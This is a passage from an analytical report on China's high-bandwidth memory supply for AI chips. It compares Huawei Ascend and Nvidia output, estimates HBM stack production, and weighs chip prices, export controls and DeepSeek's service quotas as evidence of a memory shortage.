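With only domestic HBM, Huawei would be much further behind. Epoch AI splits that larger gap into how much usable HBM each company gets and how much performance it builds around each gigabyte.

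| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with domestic HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Calculating speed per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total calculating speed | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The bandwidth gap is smaller because Huawei's processors lag further behind than its memory does. SMIC's best process in volume production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chip, and Nvidia also puts more silicon into each package. Across the industry, memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than computing speed, so being a few years behind leaves a smaller gap in bandwidth. The 96 GB version of the 950DT also uses short stacks with the same bandwidth as taller ones, which gives it about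 42 GB/s per gigabyte of memory, compared with 28 for a B300.

Across Huawei's full 2026 mix, including foreign HBM and the 950PR, its bandwidth is 5% to 6% of Nvidia's. This is the better figure for decode, but it doesn't show whether China has enough chips for its own users.

### Seven million "dies"

Grunewald and Akula made a much higher estimate in February 2026. Their best guess was that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million "dies", mainly HBM3, that year. That would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips, assuming eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield.

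The arithmetic works only if "dies" means finished stacks:

7 million stacks ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

If the 7 million were single memory dies, with eight to a stack, they would be enough for only about 77,000 chips.

Grunewald and Akula's chip estimate is two and a half times Epoch AI's 240,000. The gap in memory stacks is wider, because Grunewald and Akula count eight stacks per chip and Epoch AI counts four. Epoch AI's figures imply that all Chinese makers together produce about 1.5 million stacks for chips finished in 2026, including those that go to Huawei's competitors. Grunewald and Akula's figure of 7 million is more than four times as high. At the same 70% packaging yield, that would be enough for Chinese firms to build 1.2 million 950DTs.

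Timing could explain most of this. If CXMT started 30,000 HBM wafers every month of the year and all of them became finished chips by December, the calculation above would give about 6 million stacks, including XMC's. This is only a possible explanation, because Grunewald and Akula don't publish their wafer figures. They also call their estimate highly uncertain. CXMT's later difficulties with HBM3 make 7 million stacks very unlikely for 2026, but Chinese makers could pass that in 2027 if Wang and colleagues' wafer forecast holds and yields improve.

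### The forecast of September 2025

Patel and colleagues published a forecast for 2026 before the year began, so later estimates can test it. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, though 300,000 chips would need 2.4 million stacks even if no package failed. They thought that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends, and that without smuggling, it would make fewer than in 2025.

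The forecast of domestic HBM has held up well, though it may have been a little high. It predicted 2 million stacks, while Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips corresponds to about 1.5 million. The two are closer when counted in chips, but stacks are the fairer comparison because a 950DT uses half as many as a 910C.

The forecast of total output was less accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made nearly twice the forecast of about 800,000 chips in 2025, and excluding all those with smuggled memory still leaves about 1.27 million. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models or for serving them at scale. Huawei then reportedly planned to use such memory in half of its 2026 output, in a separate chip for prefill. The forecast was right if we count only chips with HBM, since Epoch AI expects 750,000 of them in 2026, fewer than in 2025.

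These estimates aren't independent. Patel et al. and Wang et al. both write for SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI's wafer figures also come from there. Agreement among the estimates shows only that the analysts reasoned consistently from shared inputs.

### When processors could become the limit

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's main disadvantage starts to shift from memory supply to the performance of each chip by 2028. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, memory supply explains about 80% of Nvidia's lead in computing speed in 2026 and just over half in 2028. It explains all of Nvidia's lead in bandwidth in 2026 and still about 70% in 2028, so the shift is much weaker for decode.

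This finding concerns why Huawei trails Nvidia. Epoch AI still assumes that HBM remains the binding constraint on Huawei's production through 2028, so in the model, 10% more HBM in 2028 means 10% more chips.

Processors would become the limit only if Huawei needed more logic wafers than SMIC can supply. In what they called a conservative estimate, Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips, for all customers, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. An Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, and a wafer holds about 143 such dies. Assuming 30% of the dies work, each wafer supplies enough for about 21 chips.

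Later Ascend chips will need more silicon. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, but the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the process Epoch AI expects for the 970 is only about 20% denser. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from larger dies or more of them. The table assumes that silicon area grows in proportion to performance, adjusted for the 20% density gain, and ignores packaging losses.

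| Scenario | Chips per year | Logic wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 mix | 1.07 million | about 4,000 |
| 2028, domestic HBM only | about 1 million 960s | about 8,000 |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM at ten times the domestic supply | about 11 million 960s | about 85,000 |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 3 to 4.5 million 980s | 77,000 to 115,000 |

In the first two rows, Huawei needs at most about a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity, so memory clearly limits output first. That would change if SMIC's yields were several times worse than assumed, or if SMIC used nearly all its capacity for phone processors and other designers' AI chips.

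The smuggling row is a thought experiment by Epoch AI, which calls the volume implausible. That much memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and about $300 billion or more at the price a Shenzhen broker quoted in late 2026. Epoch AI calculates that it would raise Huawei's output to 11% of Nvidia's. But the chips would require a larger number of advanced wafers than Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make for all its customers in 2027, so the supply of processors would probably limit output before the memory ran out.

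For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. This is generous, since other estimates put total capacity at 1.4 million. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. The calculation is based on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. By the estimate in the table, making that many would take as many logic wafers as SMIC's entire 2027 capacity, or half as many if the yield doubled to 60%. Huawei is also building its own factories, which could supply some of these wafers. Processors could therefore plausibly become the binding constraint around 2030 if Chinese HBM production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

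Huawei could bring this about sooner by building chips with more compute per gigabyte of memory, as Nvidia may do with its next flagship. The extra compute would help prefill and training but do little for decode.

### Memory inside imported and rented chips

HBM can reach Chinese users in Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's. An Nvidia H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, which hold 141 GB and deliver 4.8 TB/s, more than any Ascend. In January 2026, the United States began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell the H200 to China.

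Many of these sales never delivered a chip to a Chinese data centre. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped".

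China then held up most of the imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the previous quarter, but was no longer shipping any.

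At an assumed price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 90,000 H200s. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, so most of them can't have been part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may have sold them earlier, or someone other than the Chinese customers may still own them. The 600,000 figure comes from unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with the accounts.

If it is right, these chips hold 3.6 million stacks of HBM3E, more than twice what Epoch AI's model implies for all Chinese makers in 2026. They would add 2.9 EB/s of bandwidth, three quarters of the total from all the Ascends Huawei makes in the year. Beijing could ease a shortage of memory for inference within weeks by letting the chips in. It has chosen to protect demand for Chinese chips instead, so part of the shortage in late 2026 results from Chinese policy rather than from the US ban on HBM or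 CXMT's yields.

Chinese companies can also use chips that stay abroad. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each approved company may buy up to 100,000 H200s but must keep most of them outside the mainland. Washington approved ten companies, so the allowances could total a million chips, with 4.8 EB/s of bandwidth. That is more than Huawei's entire 2026 output, but it is a limit on purchases, and there is no public count of how many of these chips are running.

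Chinese companies also rent computing from foreign data centres, and the law on this changed in November 2026. BIS (2026) wrote that its new rule should stop them from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment limits. The rule includes a licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale. According to Morrison Foerster, it also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS did not say how much capacity Chinese companies rent, so nobody can tell from public evidence how much they will lose under the rule.

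### From bandwidth to tokens

The bandwidth of the chips in China limits how many tokens they can generate. The total for the end of 2026 includes the 2026 mix, the Ascends that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, and 90,000 H200s.

| Chips | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|
| 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 and 2025 | 2.4 EB/s |
| 750,000 HBM-based Ascends from 2026 | 2.7 EB/s |
| 90,000 H200s | 0.4 EB/s |
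| 750,000 950PRs | 1.2 EB/s |
| Total | 6.7 EB/s |

The total leaves out older Nvidia chips, AI chips from other Chinese designers and everything abroad. The omission could be large, since Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware.

A government figure allows a rough check of the table's total. China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops (quintillion operations per second) of AI computing at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). If the ministry counts 16-bit operations and the average chip has as much memory bandwidth for its speed as an H100, the country had about 7.4 EB/s. That is close to the table's 6.7 EB/s, but the table's figure is for the end of the year, when the total should be higher than in June. This suggests that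 the table misses a good deal.

If the 950PRs handle prefill, as Huawei intends, and all the other chips in the table handle decode, then 5.5 EB/s of memory bandwidth is available for decode. DeepSeek-R1 is useful for this calculation because Huawei engineers have measured its speed on the 910C. With conversations that start at about 4,000 tokens, the bandwidth ceiling was about 8,700 tokens per second per chip, or 2,700 tokens per second for each TB/s of bandwidth.

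The cache for a 128,000-token conversation takes up about 9 GB. A 910C set up as in that test has 96 GB left after loading its share of the weights, enough for ten such conversations. It reads about 121 GB per step, which takes 38 milliseconds and yields 17 tokens, including correct guesses. The ceiling falls to about 450 tokens per second per chip, or 140 per TB/s of memory bandwidth.

The third row of the next table uses DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash, with 256 long conversations on every four chips. All daily figures are in trillions of output tokens.

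| Model and conversation length | Ceiling per day | At 22% of the ceiling | With chips busy 71.4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 4,000 tokens | 1,300 | 290 | 210 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 128,000 tokens | 67 | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 128,000 tokens | 400 | 88 | 63 |

The 22% is the share of the ceiling that the 910C reached when each token was allowed up to 50 milliseconds. It is probably too low for long conversations with R1, where reading memory takes up more of each step. The share was 43% in the test with only eight conversations per chip, and using that figure would double the second row.

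The 71.4% is the industry ministry's utilisation rate for all of China's computing facilities in June 2026, as Xinhua reports. It does not measure utilisation during decode on Ascend chips, and no national figure for that seems to exist. Some of the chips are also used to train models, which the table does not account for.

The speed each user gets changes the result as much as the utilisation rates do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research body, found that Chinese models delivered an average of 78 tokens per second in August 2026, according to JRJ's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an AI-generated news summary. That is one token every 13 milliseconds. When Huawei's engineers limited each token to 15 milliseconds, a 910C generated 538 tokens per second instead of 1,943. If the whole fleet served R1 at about that speed, the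 210 trillion in the first row would fall to 58 trillion.

### What China reports using

Official figures for token use differ almost threefold for the same month.

| Date | Tokens per day | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
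| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID, an institute of the industry ministry |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT |

The first three figures come from a speech reported on the Fujian provincial government's website (2026). CCID published the lower figure for June at the end of October. The higher figure is more common. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) and People's Daily's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) both give it, though they may be repeating one original count.

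CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a full-year forecast of 100 quadrillion tokens, or an average of 274 trillion a day, which is between the two June figures. If daily use had climbed steadily from 140 trillion in March to 500 trillion in June and then stopped growing, the year would total about 130 quadrillion. If it was only 175 trillion in June, it would have to average about 400 trillion for the rest of the year to reach the forecast. The institutes may be counting different things, such as tokens that companies use internally or cached input.

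None of these figures separates input tokens from output tokens. In the production workload that Huawei's cloud division described, prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and answers 2,100, so output made up 14% of the total. If that share were typical, output would be about 70 trillion of 500 trillion tokens a day, or about 24 trillion of 175 trillion.

The higher count, 70 trillion, is a third of what the fleet could generate in short conversations with R1, but slightly more than it could in long ones with V4.1-Flash and over six times what it could in long ones with R1. It is also slightly more than the fleet could generate in short answers at the speed CAICT measured. The fleet could easily generate the lower count, 24 trillion, in every case except long conversations with R1. So the calculation doesn't prove a shortage of bandwidth, but if the higher count is right, the fleet has little bandwidth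 to spare. Many Chinese services use models smaller than R1, which need less bandwidth per token, and older Nvidia chips handle some of the inference.

Services must also process input, a step called prefill, which depends on computing speed. Of 500 trillion tokens a day, 430 trillion would be input. If 56% of that were already cached, the share DeepSeek has reported, about 190 trillion would remain for prefill. In Huawei's test, a 910C processed 5,655 input tokens per second. At that rate, 750,000 950PRs could handle about 370 trillion a day if they never stood idle. Prefill would take up about half of their capacity, or more if the 950PR is slower than the 910C. As agents read more text, services could run short of processors for prefill before they run short of decode capacity, and extra HBM would not relieve that shortage.

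The growth of token use is a stronger reason to expect a shortage than its level in June. By CAICT's count, token use nearly quadrupled in six months. Epoch AI expects the yearly output of Ascends with domestic HBM, measured by bandwidth, to grow about threefold a year, from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028. If demand kept growing at its recent pace, only much more efficient models could close the gap with supply. State television acknowledged in November that China couldn't add AI computing quickly and had to get more from what it had, according to Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026).

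### One copy or a whole population

All these totals are for serving a population. Running a single copy of a leading model takes very little HBM. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 875 GB of weights, which fit on eight Ascend 910Cs (64 HBM stacks) with room for more than 200 conversations of 128,000 tokens each.

| Use | Ascend 910Cs | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 64 |
| 15,000 simultaneous conversations with DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | about 2,000 |
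| 70 trillion output tokens a day from DeepSeek-R1 | about 580,000 | 4.7 million |

The second row describes the system from Huawei's test, which served 96 conversations on each of 160 decode chips at about 20 tokens per second. The third row applies the same speed to the national estimate, with chips busy 71.4% of the time, and excludes the chips used for prefill.

One copy of a model needs the same amount of memory whether an organisation trained it, downloaded it or stole it. American companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but even one with 10 trillion parameters would need only about 5 TB for its weights at 4 bits each. Forty-eight 910Cs could hold that and leave about 1 TB for conversations. They would use 384 HBM stacks, out of the 13 million China is thought to have bought before the controls. A shortage of HBM therefore can't keep a government or a large company in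 China from using a model whose weights it has.

The second row shows that an organisation with a few hundred chips, far below national scale, could run thousands of agents at once, enough for a large software project or a campaign of cyberattacks. CXMT could supply the memory for those chips even at a very poor yield. HBM becomes a limit when a company wants to offer such agents to tens of millions of customers.

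## What chip designs, prices and service limits in China show

In 2026, Chinese companies used HBM sparingly, paid more for it and rationed the services that depend on it, as they would if HBM were the binding constraint. But companies that were short of processors, or had more customers than they expected, would do some of these things too. Each observation therefore supports the claim that HBM is the constraint only to the extent that it would be surprising without an HBM shortage.

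### One processor, two kinds of memory

Huawei puts the same processor dies into the 950PR, which has slower memory, and the 950DT, which has HBM. It can sell them as a pair because a serving system can run prefill and decode on separate machines. A scheduler sends each prompt to a prefill server, which computes the KV cache and usually the first token of the answer. That server then sends the cache over the network to a decode server, which adds the conversation to its batch and generates the rest. *Prefill-Decode Disaggregation (DeepSeek)*, vLLM's guide to running its serving program on Ascend chips, describes a small DeepSeek-R1 system with two prefill servers and two decode servers.

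Transferring the cache takes little time if the cache is small. For a prompt of 98,000 tokens, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash produces about 90 MB of cache, which crosses a network link of 50 GB per second in 2 milliseconds. Llama 3 70B would produce 32 GB, which would take more than half a second.

Epoch AI infers from the low bandwidth, the purported photograph and the production timing that the 950PR's memory is close to LPDDR. The chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that fits neither category.

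A teardown could settle the question by identifying the memory dies and counting the data wires. A fast LPDDR wire carries about 9.6 gigabits per second, so 1.6 TB/s would require roughly 1,300 wires. Four HBM2E stacks would provide the same bandwidth over 4,096 slower wires. LPDDR also wouldn't need an interposer under the memory.

Splitting prefill from decode makes sense wherever HBM is expensive, even without an export ban. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei is saving its HBM for decode, as a company short of HBM should. But Nvidia, which buys more HBM than anyone else, sells a similar chip. Its RTX Pro 6000 matches Huawei's 950PR in 4-bit operations per second and in bandwidth, using graphics memory instead of HBM.

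With the 950, Huawei economised on processor silicon as well as memory. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly from TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm², which SMIC is expected to make. To illustrate how yield falls with size, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work but only 18% of 665 mm² dies, so Huawei had good reason to economise.

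Model developers are also trying to use less high-bandwidth memory, though not consistently. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released its M4 model on 3 December and promoted it as efficient on Huawei chips. According to 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), M4 reads its cache selectively and stores caches on solid-state drives. But 鉅亨網's *#昇騰950DT 新聞* reports that the model has about 2.7 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the weights would take 1.35 TB, more than nine of the larger 950DTs can hold. MiniMax evidently expects some customers to have that much fast memory.

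### How much HBM the split can save

On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei Ascend chips, and figures from two hours of live service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was already handling substantial traffic. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

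凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a prefill speed of 26,030 tokens per second per card on a 950DT system. DeepSeek therefore appears to run prefill on chips with HBM, which is surprising if HBM is its scarcest input and the 950PR does prefill just as well. But using one kind of chip for both prefill and decode is simpler, and sharing chips between the two phases raised throughput in Gu and colleagues' tests. DeepSeek may also have had little prefill to do.

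In the same two hours, the system found 97.2% of input tokens in its stored caches, so an average prompt left only about 2,800 tokens to process. Cheaper memory can replace HBM only for prefill, and caching leaves less prefill to do. If China's services process 430 trillion input tokens a day and all of them cached this much, 12 trillion would remain. About 5,400 cards running V4.1-Flash at DeepSeek's speed could handle that, while Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Most services probably reuse less and many run larger models, so the real need is higher. But as agents keep returning to the same long histories, more of the work shifts to decode, where the 950PR is weakest.

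### Whether the 950DT arrived on time

Huawei had promised the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, and DeepSeek's figures show that it was in commercial use by then. Working samples existed by June, when Shan and colleagues published an article discussing a 950DT running DeepSeek-V4. On 17 September Huawei said that its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, built around the 950DT, had begun commercial deployment at scale, according to a Tencent Technology report on the company's annual conference. Huawei Cloud scheduled its Ascend 950 service to launch on 30 September in China and on 30 November in other countries (TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)).

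It is much less clear how many 950DTs Huawei has shipped. At the conference it also announced that customers had installed more than 1,000 Ascend SuperPoDs. Some headlines linked that figure to the 950, but a 中财网 digest says those systems use the 910C. Another 中财网 digest, *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), puts Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 at 572,000 AI chips, but that was before the 950DT went on sale. DeepSeek's live service proves that some 950DTs exist, but a few hundred chips can handle a lot of traffic.

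DeepSeek has the largest reported plan. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs, mainly for inference, in a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026, and they would need at least 640,000 stacks of HBM. If Huawei delivers them on schedule, it will have obtained far more memory than CXMT's late start would suggest.

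Huawei's plans for the next generation are also hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. The 950PR came out well before the 950DT, as one would expect from a company waiting for HBM. Huawei plans to reverse the order in 2027, launching the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It had previously promised the 960 series for the end of that year. Huawei may expect more HBM soon, or it may be relying on customers to bring Korean memory, as The Information reported. A launch date doesn't commit the company to any particular volume.

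Huawei also cut its planned 960 SuperPoD from 15,488 chips to 4,096. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* cites experts who see this as a sign of limited HBM and production capacity. The inference is weak, because a given supply of chips can fill a few large systems or many small ones, and smaller systems are easier to connect and keep running. The article also quotes Xu admitting that Huawei's capacity couldn't meet demand even within China. He spoke of capacity in general, which could mean memory, processors or packaging.

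### What the chips cost

Chinese chip prices rose sharply in 2026, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (10 September 2026). The last column of the table shows the September price divided by the chip's rated bandwidth.

| Chip | Earlier price (yuan) | September price (yuan) | Rise | Yuan per TB/s |
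|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 167,000 to 208,000 in July | over 250,000 | 20% to 50% | 62,500 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 in January | over 80,000 | about 30% | 50,000 |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 in January | over 110,000 | about 22% | 34,000 |
| Cambricon 690 | not given | not given | 20% to 30% since July | |

The July range for the 950DT is calculated from the reported percentages. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, two smaller Chinese chip designers, made increases similar to Cambricon's.

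The sources blamed the price rises on the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies increasingly bought on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere paid. None of the four sellers answered Reuters, and Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had announced no price rise and couldn't predict future prices, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. That article also cites a brokerage note that says the 690 carries 196 GB of HBM3 and went into mass production in early 2026. CXMT was still struggling with HBM3 months later, so the 690's memory is almost certainly foreign.

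The size of the 950DT's price increase fits the sources' explanation. The increase is $6,200 to $12,400 per card, or $1,550 to $3,100 for each of the four stacks. The Shenzhen broker quoted by The Information said the price of HBM3E rose by more than $3,000 per unit over the year to November.

The 950PR fits this pattern less well, because it probably has no HBM, yet its price rose by a larger percentage than that of the 910C, which has eight stacks. One reason may be that Huawei bought the 910C's memory in 2024, while the 950PR needs new memory, and ordinary memory had also become much more expensive. But memory could explain the whole increase of 20,000 yuan only if its cost had risen by about $23 per gigabyte since January, which is more than the full price of $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM. Strong demand for any Chinese AI chip probably accounts for part of the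 rise.

Comparing the two versions of the 950 is more informative because they share a processor. The 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more than the 950PR. Poor yields at SMIC or immature software would affect both chips, so neither problem easily explains the price gap. Four memory stacks would cost $16,000 at the broker's price, or $20,000 per working chip if one package in five fails.

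The dies in each 950PR could instead go into a 950DT, which is priced three times as high. Huawei would apparently gain from the switch even at black-market memory prices. If it still makes hundreds of thousands of 950PRs, the most likely reason is that it can't get enough HBM. But the 950DT wasn't ready for most of the year, few customers may be willing to pay 250,000 yuan for one, and its quoted price doesn't show that anyone has bought it at that price. The argument will be much stronger if the same pattern continues through 2027.

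The 950PR provides 25% more bandwidth per yuan than the 950DT, so an operator that can tolerate slow answers can already generate tokens more cheaply with it, if the cost of extra servers is ignored. In the calculation for V4.1-Flash with 256 long conversations on four chips, each user gets about 21 tokens per second from 950PRs and 53 from 950DTs, before speculative decoding. Buyers of the 950DT pay extra mainly for speed and the ability to train models. LPDDR is therefore a poor substitute for high-bandwidth memory in services that have to respond quickly, but a reasonable one for work that can wait.

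Chinese buyers pay a lot for bandwidth at these prices. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, at which the two chips would offer equal bandwidth per dollar. At the quoted $37,000, the 950DT offers only about half as much per dollar as a $40,000 B300.

Buyers may accept high prices because the chips bring in so much revenue. DeepSeek calculated that each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a card running around the clock would recover a price of 250,000 yuan in about three months, though this leaves out servers, networking, electricity and idle time. Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated a payback period of 11.4 months for a whole Huawei cabinet and 18.1 months for an Nvidia system at Chinese prices, according to 鉅亨網. Such returns could let chipmakers raise prices even if their costs hadn't changed.

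中财网's digest on DeepSeek gives a figure of 318.1 yuan per card for an unnamed comparison platform, 2.7 times the figure for the 950DT. These figures are revenue, but the digest misreads the 950DT's lower number as a cost advantage.

### How AI services rationed their capacity

DeepSeek's prices swung widely during the year. In May it announced a permanent 75% discount on developer access to V4, which set off a price war. By the end of June it was adding a surcharge at busy hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In early August it warned customers of another substantial increase (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases*). The price of a million tokens then rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

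One would expect a company with a fixed number of chips to charge more at busy hours. But DeepSeek's off-peak price also more than doubled, so the shortage, or the company's wish for more revenue, wasn't confined to a few hours a day. The May discount is harder to explain if capacity was already tight. DeepSeek may have overestimated how many chips it would get, or the discount may have attracted more use than the company could serve.

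In mid-November DeepSeek also restricted its free app and website. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* describes daily quotas, which some people used up in less than two hours, and a limit of about 40,000 characters per input. DeepSeek also stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, and some users lost access after 72 hours. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) gives a similar account. In its notices, DeepSeek blamed busy servers and a lack of computing power, and didn't mention memory.

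Some of these limits look designed to save prefill. Once DeepSeek has deleted an old conversation's cache, it has to process the whole text again when the user returns. At DeepSeek's published prefill speed, 100,000 tokens take one card about 3.8 seconds. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes only 0.3 seconds at the bandwidth ceiling calculated for V4.1-Flash, or 1.3 seconds at 22% of that ceiling. Reprocessing the old conversation therefore takes more chip time than generating the answer, and most of that reprocessing time goes to arithmetic.

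This suggests that DeepSeek lacked chips in general, not just memory bandwidth. It doesn't rule out an HBM shortage, because if prefill runs on 950DTs, it takes time on chips that could be decoding. Keeping old caches would take space on solid-state drives, which have also become more expensive.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, responded to a shortage by buying from more suppliers. In June Reuters reported that Iluvatar would deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mainly for inference. By September the number was 100,000, and Iluvatar had given up chips meant for its own use. Reuters attributed the change to computing constraints. The increase is mild evidence against a hard limit on memory across the industry, since at least one designer found a way to deliver more. But if Iluvatar took the chips from other customers, total supply may not have grown.

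### Telling an HBM shortage from other causes

The table shows which explanations would lead one to expect each observation.

| Observation | HBM shortage specific to China | Worldwide memory shortage | Poor yields at SMIC | Immature software | Limits on Nvidia chips | Rising demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory in the 950PR | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Smaller processor dies in the 950 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
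| Higher price of the 950PR | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Large price gap between the 950DT and 950PR | yes | yes | no | no | no | partly |
| HBM several times dearer in China than abroad | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek's surcharges and quotas | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The worldwide memory shortage is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs had risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025, and Micron expects supply to stay tight beyond 2027. Even Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 GB for its Rubin Ultra chip, down from the 1 TB in early reports. But a global shortage would raise HBM prices everywhere, so it couldn't by itself keep them several times higher in China. The export controls are the obvious reason for that difference. The evidence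 for the price difference comes from anonymous sources, but Reuters's sources and the broker cited by The Information agree.

Poor yields at SMIC probably raise the cost of every Ascend chip, but Huawei still doubled its shipments in the first half of 2026. To do that, it must have used more processor dies, either newly made or from its stock of TSMC dies.

Immature software has delayed some work. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't get a training run to finish. But bad software makes a chip less useful, which should lower its price. Inference has also improved faster than training. DeepSeek's live service is fast, and by early December DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba's Qwen team and Zhipu had all adapted their main models to the 950DT. Better software may have helped raise prices by making each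 Ascend more useful.

Limits on Nvidia chips shift a lot of demand to Chinese suppliers. The market researcher IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Tencent Technology. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them and Chinese companies about 1.65 million. If Nvidia's sales fell by half, Chinese companies would have to increase theirs by two thirds to keep the total unchanged. The extra demand would raise the price of Chinese chips with or without HBM, as happened with the 950PR. The two explanations also overlap, because each Nvidia H200 kept out of China contains six stacks of HBM.

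Demand is rising quickly. 中财网 reports that China Mobile ordered more than 72,600 AI cards, worth about 30 billion yuan, in two rounds of bidding, and that China Telecom set a ceiling of 25.8 billion yuan for a single purchase. Demand on this scale is enough to explain DeepSeek's quotas, but not why chipmakers haven't produced more. The people who spoke to Reuters in October named advanced memory as the reason.

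A shortage of packaging capacity could produce some of the same effects as an HBM shortage. It would also make the 950DT scarce and expensive, because that chip needs an interposer and a difficult assembly step that a 950PR with LPDDR would avoid. But chipmakers with more HBM stacks than they could package would have no reason to pay several times the world price for more.
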